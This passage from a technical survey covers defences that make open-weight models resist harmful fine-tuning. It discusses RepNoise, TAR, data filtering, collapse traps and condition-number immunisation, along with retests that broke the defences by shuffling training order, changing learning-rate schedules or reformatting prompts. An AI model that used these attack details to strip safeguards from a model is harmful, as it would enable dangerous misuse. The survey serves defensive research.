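where |H| is the determinant of the Hessian, which at the bottom of a bowl is the product of the curvatures in all directions. A narrow, steep-sided valley thus counts as higher than a wide one of the same depth, and with enough noise it may stop acting as a valley at all. From this they derive an expected training time that grows exponentially with the difference in complexity between the two tasks, divided by D.

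The formula in the paper gives an expected time, whereas weak resistance depends on the fastest attack. A defender therefore cannot use it as a lower limit on t_φ, which would establish weak resistance for a given budget by calculation. The attacker also controls the noise term through the learning rate and the batch size, and more noise shortens the expected time. The derivation further assumes very small steps and noise that is equally strong in every direction, which Achille and colleagues acknowledge is not true of real networks.

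Their experiments used image classifiers. Training took longer the more labels they replaced with random ones in a set of photographs, and the increase followed the predicted curve once they had fitted its constants to the data. Networks also transferred more easily from a complex task to a related simple one than the other way round, and for some pairs of tasks fine-tuning never converged. This is decent evidence that the geometry of the loss affects training time, but it is a long way from a guarantee about a language model whose attacker is free to change the training method.

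*Representation Noising* used a simplified version of the formula, without the curvature term, to motivate its defence. In May 2025, Zheng and colleagues proposed a geometric definition of immunisation based instead on the condition number.

### Limits of the definition

The 2024 definition describes harmful training as supervised fine-tuning, in which the attacker supplies both the prompts and the desired answers. In reinforcement learning, the attacker supplies a reward instead. The model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones with high rewards more probable. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2025) treats this as a separate problem and defends against it by training the model to answer harmful requests with very short refusals, which are so similar that the attacker's reward can barely distinguish between them. This defence has no obvious counterpart in supervised fine-tuning, where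 the attacker supplies the answers, so a model could resist one kind of training and not the other.

People were already using other methods when the paper came out. In February 2024, Rosati, Wehner and their co-authors searched the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found 267 models under the keyword "uncensored" and 43 under "toxic". Some makers had trained their models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, while others had merged the parameters of existing models. Merging itself involves no training steps, so t_φ does not measure the resources it requires.

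Even for supervised fine-tuning, a step is an awkward measure of the attacker's effort, because it may involve four examples or four thousand and may update every parameter or only a small LoRA correction. Counting tokens, as in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, at least measures how much text the attacker has to process.

The harm measure is another weak point. In *Representation Noising*, a network with random initial parameters scored up to 0.86 for harmfulness after training on 10,000 examples, compared with 0.74 for the attacked chat model. It had learned to imitate harmful text but had hardly learned to give competent help. A classifier that scores only the wording cannot distinguish imitation from competent help, and the toilet example shows that a low score can be just as misleading about the state of the model.

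Defenders choose f and φ themselves, so two developers can both truthfully say that their models withstand 10,000 steps but mean different things, unless they used the same measure, threshold and range of attacks.

The definition assumes that the defender has already decided what is harmful. The researchers found no models on Hugging Face explicitly trained for fraud or other crimes. Many of the models there were for role-play, including erotic role-play, which some communities consider harmful and others do not. A model that cannot learn to write erotic fiction passes the resistance test if the developer puts such texts in D_harmful, but fails the trainability test if the developer puts them in D_harmless.

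## 2024 to 2025: behavioural claims retested

In 2024, two research groups published defences for language models and reported that these defences withstood far longer attacks than ordinary safety training does. Both released defended models, so other researchers could repeat the attacks. The results turned out to depend on details that no definition of immunisation had mentioned, such as the order of the attacker's training examples.

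### RepNoise

In *Representation Noising*, Rosati and colleagues set out to meet all four immunisation conditions with a method they called RepNoise. Each layer of a language model turns its input into a list of numbers, a representation, and passes it to the next layer. Earlier studies had suggested that safety training leaves the representations of harmful text intact and merely steers the output away from them, which would explain why fine-tuning brings harmful behaviour back so quickly. RepNoise is meant to erase their content. It trains the model to minimise

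loss on harmless text + α × noise term − β × loss on harmful text,

where the noise term measures how much the representations of harmful text differ from random noise, and α and β set the weight of each part.

The argument for the noise term comes from information theory. Call the input X, its representation Z and the output Y. The model computes Y from Z, so

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If Z is pure noise, it reveals nothing about the question, and neither can an answer computed from it. This applies to the model as released. Fine-tuning changes the layers that produce Z, so the inequality alone does not limit what an attacker can restore. For that, Rosati and colleagues rely on their simplified version of the formula by Achille and colleagues.

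In Rosati and colleagues' tests, the attacker has the weights but changes them only by supervised fine-tuning. They attacked Llama 2 Chat with 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails, at three learning rates. On a scale from 0 to 1, the undefended model's harm score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the model defended with RepNoise never scored above 0.13. The protection came from the noise term, since the rest of the objective is a type of defence that had already failed on this model. The defended model also learned five harmless tasks as well as the original did, including ViGGO, on which the group's earlier attempt had failed. They measure attack size in examples, although the definition they adopt counts training steps.

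RepNoise generalised only partly. When a category such as violence was left out of the defence and then used in the attack, the score stayed at or below 0.14. But HEx-PHI, a separate collection of harmful questions, was different enough to break the defence. Higher learning rates combined with more data also broke it. The paper says that RepNoise is not yet a comprehensive defence.

### TAR

A few months later, Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a definition that pairs a safety measure with a capability measure. Let θ_G be the parameters of a model with safeguard G. The safeguard is tamper-resistant if

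safety(attack(θ_G)) is high across a broad range of strong attacks,

and the defender must also keep

capability(θ_G) high.

The attacker may change the weights freely but has limited computing power, for example enough for 1,000 to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. This is close to weak resistance plus stability, but it has no harmfulness threshold φ, does not define a "broad" range or a "strong" attack, and does not require the model to remain trainable.

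In their main experiments, they measured safety as the error rate on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. Each question has four options, so guessing gets about 25% right. They measured capability with MMLU, a broad exam-style test, excluding subjects related to the restricted one.

Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), begins by pushing the model's representations of hazardous text towards random vectors, much as RepNoise does. It then simulates attacks, as MLAC did. In each of 750 rounds, simulated attackers fine-tune copies of the model for 64 steps, and TAR updates the original to minimise

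λ₁ × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ).

L_TR is low when an attacked copy's next-word predictions on a hazardous text are highly uncertain. L_retain is the loss on harmless text plus a penalty for changing the representations of that text. Tamirisa and colleagues based L_TR on uncertainty because raising the attacker's loss, as MLAC does, had disrupted only the first few steps of an attack.

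TAR was tested on Llama 3 8B Instruct against 28 fine-tuning attacks, most lasting 1,000 steps and some 5,000. The undefended model answered 70.5% of the biology questions correctly. With TAR, accuracy was 24.0% before the attacks and averaged 31.3% after them, while four other defences ended between 57% and 60%. In one attack, the attacker's loss stopped falling after 200 steps and stayed above 7 for the remaining 800. TAR also lowered accuracy on the harmless MMLU questions from 67.3% to 54.9%. Two of the 28 attacks used LoRA, and TAR did not withstand them.

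In the August 2024 abstract of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance to "thousands of steps" of fine-tuning. By the time the paper appeared at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, they had reduced the claim to hundreds of steps.

### The attacks repeated

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested the released models in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They attacked the models only by fine-tuning, as in the original threat models, and mostly in settings that the models were originally claimed to withstand.

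The smallest change Qi and colleagues made was to shuffle the attacker's examples. The RepNoise code had always presented them in the same order, so every run of an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times in different random orders. At the two higher learning rates, the most harmful of the five models scored almost the same as an attacked model without RepNoise. They also ran three of the attacks on TAR five times each. The original paper had reported no recovery of biology knowledge for two of these attacks and about 45% accuracy for the third. For each attack, the best of the five new runs exceeded 60%. The originally reported figures were within the range of the new results, so the first tests were accurate but had sampled an attack with variable results only once.

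The definition of weak resistance therefore needs a rule for counting repeated attempts. If a 1,000-step attack succeeds in one run out of five, the attacker needs five runs on average, or 5,000 steps in total. A defender could reasonably count this as an increase in the training required, but limiting each run to 1,000 steps does not prevent the attack.

Qi and colleagues also replaced the custom training programs with a widely used public one, and the attacks on both defences succeeded more consistently. An attack on TAR that had sometimes failed became reliable with a slightly different learning-rate schedule. They raised the first released TAR model's accuracy from about 25% to more than 45% without training it. To do this, they put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its whole answer instead of comparing the probabilities it assigned to the letters A to D.

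Tamirisa and colleagues then released a second version without this weakness, but it often answered harmless biology questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 4.8%, compared with 74.4% for the original model, while its MMLU score was only about eleven points lower. The capability part of the definition therefore depends on the choice of test as much as the safety part does.

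Qi and colleagues also object to how the original paper summarised its results. Twenty of the 28 attacks on the biology safeguard used the same dataset with different settings, and an average gives little weight to the two successful LoRA attacks. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 25% and two restored it to 70%, the average would be 28%, which looks like a success even though an attacker would use one of the two that worked. The 2024 immunisation conditions avoid this problem if t_φ is the minimum over all attacks, but readers cannot work out the minimum from a published average.

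Qi and colleagues also tested whether the defences worked by removing knowledge from the model. If they did, training on unrelated material should not bring that knowledge back. But after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the RepNoise model largely recovered its ability to answer harmful questions. TAR's biology scores also largely recovered after training on the data that TAR was supposed to leave alone. The RepNoise result conflicts with that of Rosati and colleagues, who had reported that the defence withstood harmless fine-tuning. Still, the recoveries suggest that much of the supposedly erased information remained in the weights.

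Qi and colleagues proposed another explanation for TAR. In the attacks that failed, the gradients were very large in the first few steps and the loss jumped, probably because the oversized updates damaged the model. When they changed the schedule so that the jump largely disappeared, the loss fell smoothly towards zero. The plateau that Tamirisa and colleagues observed may therefore have resulted from a particular way of training rather than from what the model knew.

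### Thousands of examples and hundreds of steps

Casper and colleagues describe a similar pattern across the field. Papers that introduce defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers test the defences, the best withstand only several hundred steps. Models whose defences do survive repeated fine-tuning tend to lose much of their general knowledge and fluency.

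Some of this difference comes from measuring attacks in examples in one case and steps in the other. At 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples make 313 steps, so a claim about 10,000 examples and a finding of several hundred steps could describe the same attack. Units do not explain the difference for TAR, because attacks of 1,000 steps, with 32 or 64 examples per step, failed in the original tests but succeeded in the repeats.

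Casper and colleagues point out that several thousand fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a large number of steps is not necessarily expensive. They suggest that obtaining the training data might be a greater obstacle, but say this is unclear.

### Models that never learned the material

RepNoise and TAR start from a model that already has the unwanted knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to prevent models from learning it. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their stronger filter discarded documents containing at least two terms from a specialist list, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A more selective version, used in the last phase of training, also used a classifier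 to assess those documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The models were then fine-tuned on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. Those pretrained on filtered data withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as those with defences added after pretraining. They also passed the test that RepNoise and TAR had failed. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia articles left their biology scores unchanged, whereas circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's representations of harmful text, quickly stopped working.

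This is better evidence of removal than a low score before an attack. O'Brien and colleagues also noticed that always choosing the longest option gives 46% on the biology part of WMDP, so a model can score well above chance without knowing any biology. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a format in which the model never sees the options side by side. The same weakness makes the 45% that Qi and colleagues obtained from the first TAR model harder to interpret, though not their scores above 60%.

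O'Brien and colleagues tested their own models, and their main comparison was four runs at a single learning rate, two with full fine-tuning and two with LoRA. RepNoise and TAR also looked strong until other people tested them.

A model's ignorance before fine-tuning is a different property from its resistance to fine-tuning. The random networks in the experiments by Henderson and colleagues had learned nothing about gender, yet one could learn to identify it from ten biographies. Filtering training data helps because an attacker has to find the missing material and train the model on it. The amount of training needed depends on the subject and on how learning is measured. In Glarou and Jaggi's study, a model that had missed medical documents caught up after only 0.10 million tokens, compared with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Glarou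 and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted the text of medical papers, which may improve long before a model can answer difficult questions about them.

Filtering training data also does not stop a model from using information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract with each question. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. A behavioural criterion must therefore specify whether the harm measure f applies to the model alone or to the model with a search engine.

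According to Casper and colleagues, filtering a whole scientific field out of the training data can produce a durable safeguard, but filtering for toxicity or for compliance with harmful requests does not. Producing abusive text takes little specialist knowledge that filtering could remove.

### Collapse as a defence

In the first demonstration of the immunisation conditions, the model passed the resistance test only because the attack made it output gibberish. Two papers from May 2025 propose deliberately making models break down in this way when attacked.

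*CTRAP* (2025) describes a "collapse trap" that stays dormant unless someone attempts harmful fine-tuning. During the defence, the method calculates where one harmful training step would take the parameters and trains the model so that its general abilities break down there. When the researchers then fine-tuned the protected model on harmful data, its loss on that data fell, which normally means an attack is working, but a separate measure of collapse rose sharply. Harmless fine-tuning left both measures nearly unchanged. On a mixture of harmful and harmless data, the model learned the harmful material more slowly and collapsed more slowly.

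*Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) introduces SEAM, which links harmful and harmless learning so that progress in one undoes the other. A little calculus shows how such a link can work. Let g_harm be the gradient of the harmful loss and g_good that of the harmless loss. A small step of size η down the harmful slope changes the harmless loss by about

−η × (g_harm · g_good),

where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, the sum in brackets is negative and the harmless loss rises. The attacker then has to choose between a model that refuses and a model that no longer works.

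The 2024 conditions do not rule out collapse, so a model that collapses under harmful fine-tuning can count as immunised. One practical argument for counting it is that a model that writes nonsense cannot help anyone plan a crime, and the damage is confined to the attacker's copy. Another is that collapse avoids the difficult job of removing knowledge from the weights. Henderson and colleagues had asked only that the attacker gain nothing from starting with the released model, and a model that breaks whenever someone trains it to do harm could meet that standard.

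One objection to relying on collapse is that the attacker still has the original download. A failed run uses some computing time, but the attacker can then start again with other settings or keep a copy from before the collapse. The knowledge may also still be in the weights, and RepNoise and TAR show how easily an apparent loss of knowledge can be reversed. The collapsed model may be repairable. Collapse is also a poor outcome for fine-tuning services, because a customer whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples could end up with a damaged model.

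The two sides could agree on a more exact test. Let g measure general ability, and let γ be the lowest ability at which a model is of use to the attacker. An attack succeeds if, at some step t,

f(M*_t) > φ and g(M*_t) ≥ γ.

A collapse-based defence works if no attack within the budget produces such a model, even partway through training. For weapons research γ would be high, so a badly damaged model would be harmless, but for abusive messages γ would be close to zero, so partial collapse would not prevent harm. The SEAM paper itself identifies the most important missing experiment, an attack that trains for a particular harmful task while preserving the model's other abilities. The slower collapse of CTRAP models on mixed data makes that experiment more necessary.

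Collapse also protects only against people who train the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, note that defences against fine-tuning are designed on the assumption that an attacker must teach the model something harmful, although pretraining already gives models a good deal of knowledge. They raised the success rate of harmful requests to protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96% without any fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that tamper-resistance must cover more than harmful fine-tuning, because users can manipulate prompts or internal representations with much less effort. Neither criticism refutes a claim limited to fine-tuning, but a developer who wants to prevent harm needs more than resistance to fine-tuning.

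### Finite tests and unlimited attacks

Testers can run only some of the attacks that a behavioural criterion covers, and the repeats by Qi and colleagues show that even one choice of data and settings defines a family of attacks. If an attack succeeds in a fifth of its runs, a tester who tries it once will miss it 80% of the time. Five runs will all fail about 33% of the time, and the tester needs 14 to have a 95% chance of seeing a success. Testing other learning rates, datasets or training methods takes more runs still.

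A low harm score after an attack also doesn't show why the defence held. The model may lack the knowledge, the knowledge may be hard to reach, or that particular training run may have become unstable, and each cause has different consequences for the next attacker. Researchers who prefer geometric criteria want to measure the obstacle itself, in the slope or curvature of the harmful loss, and derive from it how training will behave.

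Supporters of behavioural testing can reply that better tests narrow the gap. Testing a wider range of settings, as the later test suite TamperBench does, makes it less likely that an ordinary change of settings will overturn a result. Attackers who know how a defence works can search for weaknesses even more efficiently. Qi and colleagues found the weak point in TAR by examining its loss and gradients, and then needed only a small change to the schedule to exploit it. They recommend that researchers design attacks for each defence in this way, repeat them with different random orders and state exactly which attacks a claim covers. They take as their example the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

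Developers are far from having such a rating for language models. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it with harmful fine-tuning before release. Qi and colleagues also warn that in a neighbouring field, the study of inputs designed to fool neural networks, knowledgeable attackers have kept breaking published defences after a decade of work on how to test those defences.

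## May 2025: immunisation defined by the condition number

Zheng and colleagues looked for a definition of immunisation that a developer could check by calculation instead of by running attacks. They also wanted to know when immunisation is possible. They began with a case simple enough to analyse on paper, in which the model is linear and the attacker trains only the last layer. They presented the results in July 2025 at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

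### Linear probing

An image classifier has a feature extractor, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, and a final linear layer, which scores each possible label with a weighted sum of the features. In linear probing, people keep the feature extractor fixed and train a new final layer for a new task. This takes much less computation than full fine-tuning and suits tasks with few examples.

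Let θ be the parameters of the feature extractor, w the weights of the new layer and D_H the harmful dataset. The attacker looks for

min over w: L(D_H, w, θ).

The defender chooses θ before release, and in this threat model the attacker changes only w. The relevant Hessian therefore describes how the harmful loss curves as w changes. With 512 features and one output, it is a 512 × 512 matrix, much smaller than the Hessian of a whole network.

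### The convergence bound

The larger the condition number κ = σ_max/σ_min, the more the steepest direction of a loss slows training along the shallowest. Zheng and colleagues rely on a textbook result about losses that are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction, like a bowl. For gradient descent with a suitable constant learning rate,

‖w_t − w*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t ‖w_0 − w*‖².

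Here w_0 is the starting point, w_t is the point after t steps, and w* is the lowest point of the bowl. The double bars stand for length, so ‖w_t − w*‖ is the remaining distance to w*. At κ = 1, the bowl is perfectly round, and one step reaches the bottom. At κ = 100, the bound shrinks by only 1% per step. For large κ, the bound takes about 4.6κ steps to shrink a hundredfold, so doubling κ roughly doubles the number of steps.

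For an exact bowl, the one-parameter parabola shows where the bound comes from. At a learning rate of 1/σ_max, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum along a direction of curvature σ by 1 − σ/σ_max. This factor is zero in the steepest direction and 1 − 1/κ in the shallowest, so the shallowest direction limits how fast training converges. Each step multiplies the squared distance by at most (1 − 1/κ)², so training needs only about half as many steps as the bound allows.

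The inequality limits how slow training can be but doesn't rule out fast training. Nguyen and colleagues later argued that a large κ is not enough to make training slow.

### Definition 3.1

Write κ_H(θ) for the condition number of the harmful task's Hessian when the attacker probes the feature extractor θ, and κ_P(θ) for the same quantity on the pretraining task, which stands in for harmless uses. Let I be the identity, a "feature extractor" that passes the input through unchanged. In Zheng and colleagues' Definition 3.1, a feature extractor θ_I is immunised if:

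(a) κ_H(θ_I) ≫ κ_H(I);

(b) κ_P(θ_I) ≤ κ_P(I);

(c) the lowest pretraining loss anyone can reach with θ_I is about the same as the lowest they could reach with any feature extractor.

Parts (a), (b) and (c) roughly correspond to the 2024 conditions of resistance, trainability and stability, respectively. Part (b) is narrower than trainability because it covers only the task on which the developer has already trained the model. No part corresponds to the 2024 condition of generalisation, which requires the defence to work also on harmful data the defender has not seen.

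Part (a) compares the immunised model with the raw input rather than with the original model. Suppose that κ_H is 1,000 for raw pixels, 10 for the original model's features and 500 after immunisation. Immunisation has made the harmful task's conditioning 50 times worse, but the model fails part (a) because 500 is still below 1,000. Conversely, an original model whose features suit the harmful task poorly enough could pass part (a) without any immunisation.

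The choice makes sense if the aim, as for Henderson and colleagues in 2022, is that the release should give an attacker no head start. An attacker can always ignore the released feature extractor and work from the raw input, so a model that is harder to use than the raw input doesn't help them. But it also leaves them no worse off than before the release. In the linear case, if training on the immunised features is too slow, they can discard them and train on the raw inputs at the original speed.

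### The Hessian of a linear probe

Zheng and colleagues assume that the feature extractor is a square matrix θ, so an input x has the features xᵀθ. Stack the harmful inputs as the rows of a matrix X and their labels as Y. With squared loss, the attacker minimises

‖Xθw − Y‖².

The gradient with respect to w is 2θᵀXᵀ(Xθw − Y). Differentiating again removes Y and leaves 2θᵀXᵀXθ. The factor of 2 cancels when one singular value is divided by another, so the paper drops it and writes

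H = θᵀKθ, with K = XᵀX.

The matrix K, which the paper calls the data covariance, records how widely the inputs spread in each direction. In directions where they spread widely, a small change in w shifts many predictions by a lot, so the loss is steep. The defender cannot change K but can use θ to stretch or squeeze the inputs before they reach the attacker's layer.

Stretching affects harmful and harmless inputs alike, because both pass through the same θ. Proposition 3.2 in the paper describes the result. If θ stretches the direction u_i by a factor s_i, and the data have main directions q_j with spreads γ_j, the proposition gives the singular values of H as

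σ_i = s_i² × sum over j of (u_i · q_j)² γ_j.

The term (u_i · q_j)² is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions, so the sum is a weighted average of the data's spreads, with the most weight on the directions closest to u_i. To raise κ_H without raising κ_P, the defender has to find directions along which one dataset has a large spread and the other a small one. Zheng and colleagues conclude that immunisation depends on the angles between the main directions of the two datasets.

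The formula is exact when the directions u_i coincide with the main directions of the data, but not in general. The proof treats a matrix with unit-length rows as though they were also perpendicular to each other. For example, if K = diag(4, 1) and θ rotates the axes by 45 degrees while hardly stretching them, the true curvatures stay very close to 4 and 1, but the formula gives about 2.5 for both. The error does not affect the form of the Hessian, θᵀKθ, on which the algorithm depends.

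### A worked example

Suppose the inputs have just two coordinates. The harmful inputs vary more along the first and the harmless ones more along the second:

K_H = diag(4, 1) and K_P = diag(1, 4).

On the raw inputs, both tasks have a condition number of 4. Now let θ = diag(2, 1), which doubles the first coordinate. The Hessian contains θ twice, so the first entry of each matrix grows fourfold:

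harmful: θᵀK_Hθ = diag(16, 1), so κ_H rises from 4 to 16;

harmless: θᵀK_Pθ = diag(4, 4), so κ_P falls from 4 to 1.

Under the convergence bound, each step an attacker takes on the raw inputs multiplies the squared distance to the best weights by 0.75, so the attacker needs 17 steps to cut it a hundredfold. With θ in place, the factor is 15/16 and the attacker needs 72 steps. The harmless task needs one step.

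If the two datasets have the same shape, so that K_H = K_P, then κ_H(θ) = κ_P(θ) for every θ. Part (a) requires this number to be far above its starting value and part (b) requires that it not rise, so no feature extractor meets both.

Between these two cases, the datasets themselves limit what a defender can achieve. For each direction, divide the spread of the harmful inputs by that of the harmless inputs, and let ρ be the largest of these ratios divided by the smallest. Then, for any invertible θ,

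κ_H(θ) ≤ ρ × κ_P(θ).

This is because each harmful curvature equals the harmless curvature in the same direction times one of the ratios. In the example, the ratios run from 1/4 to 4, so ρ is 16. θ = diag(2, 1) already reaches the limit. A defender willing to give up the improvement on the harmless task can use θ = diag(4, 1), which raises κ_H to 64 and brings κ_P back to 4, as part (b) allows.

This limit corrects Zheng and colleagues' remark that no θ can maximise κ_H and minimise κ_P at once if the main directions of the two datasets are perfectly aligned, in the same order of importance. The relative spreads along those directions matter as well as the angles between them. For example, K_P = diag(100, 1) and K_H = diag(2, 1) are aligned in exactly this way, but θ = diag(1, 10) lowers κ_P from 100 to 1 and raises κ_H from 2 to 50, which satisfies (a) on any ordinary reading of "much greater".

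The Hessian does not depend on Y, so the definition also cannot distinguish between two tasks that use the same inputs. Henderson and colleagues used the same biographies to predict profession and gender, so K_H = K_P, and no linear feature extractor could meet Definition 3.1. Many real cases are like this, because the same photographs or messages can be used for harmless or harmful purposes.

### Two regularisers and an algorithm

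To find a suitable θ for real data, Zheng and colleagues add two regularisers (penalty terms) to the ordinary training loss. One of them, borrowed from earlier work on numerical stability, is small when the curvatures are nearly equal:

R_well(H) = ½ ( σ_max² − average of all σ_i² ).

They designed the other, which is small when the lowest curvature is far below the rest:

R_ill(H) = 2 / ( average of all σ_i² − σ_min² ).

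In the worked example, θ = diag(2, 1) changes the harmless curvatures from 1 and 4 to 4 and 4, which lowers R_well from 3.75 to 0. It changes the harmful curvatures from 4 and 1 to 16 and 1, which lowers R_ill from 0.27 to 0.016.

κ is an awkward target to optimise directly because it depends only on the largest and smallest singular values. Both regularisers have simple gradients as long as the extreme singular value each one uses is unique. A gradient step on R_ill, applied to the matrix itself, enlarges every singular value except the smallest by the same factor, and shrinks the smallest relative to the others. A small enough step on R_ill is certain to raise κ, and one on R_well is likewise certain to lower it.

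The developer can change only θ, however, and not the Hessian itself. The gradient with respect to θ contains an extra factor K, which would spoil the guarantee, so the algorithm multiplies it by the inverse of K to cancel that factor. The complete objective is

λ_H R_ill(H_H(θ)) + λ_P R_well(H_P(θ)) + L(D_P, ω, θ),

where ω is the final layer for the pretraining task, H_H and H_P are the two Hessians, and λ_H and λ_P set the strength of the regularisers. The three terms correspond to parts (a), (b) and (c). In each round, the algorithm takes a training step on ω, computes the two Hessians from the inputs and then takes a step on θ using all three gradients. It needs the harmful inputs but no harmful labels, and unlike MLAC, IMMA or TAR, it does not simulate an attacker.

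The guarantees cover each regulariser on its own, but the algorithm applies both at once, together with the training loss, so a step that raises κ_H may also raise κ_P. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and say the balance depends on choosing λ_H and λ_P well. R_ill is also an imperfect stand-in for κ, because multiplying all the curvatures by ten divides R_ill by a hundred without changing κ.

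### Experiments on linear models

Zheng and colleagues introduced a measure called the relative immunisation ratio (RIR):

RIR = ( κ_H(θ_I) / κ_H(I) ) / ( κ_P(θ_I) / κ_P(I) ).

The first bracket is the factor by which immunisation changes the harmful condition number, and the second is the same factor for the harmless one. The worked example has an RIR of (16/4)/(1/4) = 16. Successful immunisation should give an RIR far above 1.

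The first test used a public dataset of house sales, with 79 facts about each house. The harmful task was to predict the sale price of houses in one type of planning zone, and the harmless task was to predict the plot size of houses in the other zones. The second test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a yes-or-no task for each of the ten digits. It covered every pair of harmful and harmless digits, 90 in all. None of these tasks is really harmful, but the mathematics does not depend on that.

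They compared the full method with R_ill alone, with a version of IMMA adapted to linear models, and with direct optimisation of κ. The table shows the factor by which each method multiplied the two condition numbers, averaged over several runs.

| Method | Houses: harmful κ | Houses: harmless κ | Houses: RIR | Digits: harmful κ | Digits: harmless κ | Digits: RIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R_ill alone | 90.0 | 72.4 | 1.2 | 14.8 | 8.7 | 1.9 |
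| IMMA | 7.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Direct optimisation of κ | 1.5 | 0.016 | 92.6 | 3.2 | 0.76 | 69.7 |
| Full method | 18.9 | 0.053 | 356.2 | 6.3 | 0.15 | 70.0 |

R_ill alone obstructed the harmful task the most, but it obstructed the harmless one almost as much. IMMA had the same problem on a smaller scale. Only the full method and direct optimisation obstructed mainly the harmful task, and direct optimisation's RIR varied widely on the digits, with a standard deviation of 54. By the paper's count, the full method succeeded on all 90 pairs of digits, direct optimisation on 58, IMMA on one and R_ill alone on none.

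The house-price results also show that a method can get a high RIR without making the harmful task much harder. Direct optimisation scored 92.6, although it multiplied the harmful condition number by only 1.5. Nearly all of the score came from making the harmless task easier. A method that halved κ_H and cut κ_P a hundredfold would score 50 even though it made the attacker's work easier. Anyone using RIR therefore needs to look at its two parts separately.

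On the housing data, Zheng and colleagues also ran the training, because a larger κ helps a defender only if it slows the attacker down. They used gradient descent with exact line search, which picks the learning rate that lowers the loss most at each step, and measured how far w still was from its best value. Line search makes the comparison fairer than any single fixed learning rate would. Compared with training on the raw inputs, the fully immunised feature extractor slowed convergence on the harmful task and sped it up on the harmless one. R_ill alone and IMMA slowed convergence on both tasks. This ordering matches the theoretical prediction.

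### Experiments on deep networks

To apply the method to real feature extractors, which are nonlinear, Zheng and colleagues replaced the inputs X in the Hessian with the features that the network computes from X. They used two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs: ResNet18, a fairly small convolutional network, and a vision transformer (ViT). The harmful task was either telling apart 196 car models or sorting pictures by country. They retrained only the last few layers, for two or three passes through the harmful data.

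They also changed the baseline. In these experiments, RIR compares the immunised network with the original one instead of with the raw input, so it no longer tests part (a) as Definition 3.1 states it. For most developers the new comparison is more useful, because a linear probe on raw pixels is a poor classifier and nobody would choose it over a trained network. These are the results for the full method:

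| Network and harmful task | Harmful κ | Harmless κ | RIR | ImageNet accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, cars | 2.4 | 0.70 | 3.5 | 68.2%, 62.4% |
| ResNet18, countries | 3.3 | 0.40 | 8.7 | 68.2%, 65.0% |
| ViT, cars | 7.9 | 0.32 | 34.5 | 81.8%, 82.8% |
| ViT, countries | 20.9 | 0.70 | 41.3 | 81.8%, 83.2% |

The full method had the highest RIR in all four cases. Accuracy also rose most slowly with the fully immunised networks when Zheng and colleagues trained linear probes on the car pictures. ResNet18 became noticeably worse at its original task, but the three other methods also lowered its score by between four and five points in the car experiment, so much of the loss may come from the retraining itself.

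The effects are modest in terms of attacker effort. The number of steps in the convergence bound grows in proportion to κ, so a factor of 2.4 turns an attack of 1,000 steps into one of about 2,400, and the best result, a factor of 20.9, turns it into one of about 21,000. Training a linear probe takes so little compute that an attacker could still run either attack.

The condition numbers are rough estimates. To save memory, Zheng and colleagues computed each one from 100 examples at a time and averaged over 20 groups. ResNet18 has 512 features and the ViT has 768, but 100 examples can show curvature in at most 100 directions, so the estimated curvature in all other directions is zero. The paper's definition of κ leaves out zero singular values, so each group's estimate describes only the directions its 100 examples covered.

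These experiments concern an attacker who trains only the last layer. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the Hessian leaves out the parameters of the feature extractor, which an attacker with the weights can also train. They adapted Zheng and colleagues' method to Llama 2 and fine-tuned the model on a mixture of harmful and harmless data. Depending on the harmless task, 28% to 39% of its answers to malicious prompts were harmful, compared with 24% to 36% for a model with ordinary safety training. Nguyen and colleagues ran this comparison to show the advantages of their own method, and they applied the earlier method well outside the setting it was designed for. Still, the result is direct evidence that success on linear probes does not carry over to language models. Rosati and colleagues later tried to control curvature through the weight matrices inside the network.

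### Known data and an unspecified "much greater"

The definition depends on the attacker's inputs, which the defender has to know in advance. In the worked example, the defender prepared for harmful inputs with K_H = diag(4, 1). If the attacker's inputs have K_H = diag(1, 4) instead, θ = diag(2, 1) lowers the condition number from 4 to 1 and speeds up the attack. A check for generalisation, as in the 2024 conditions, would detect this failure.

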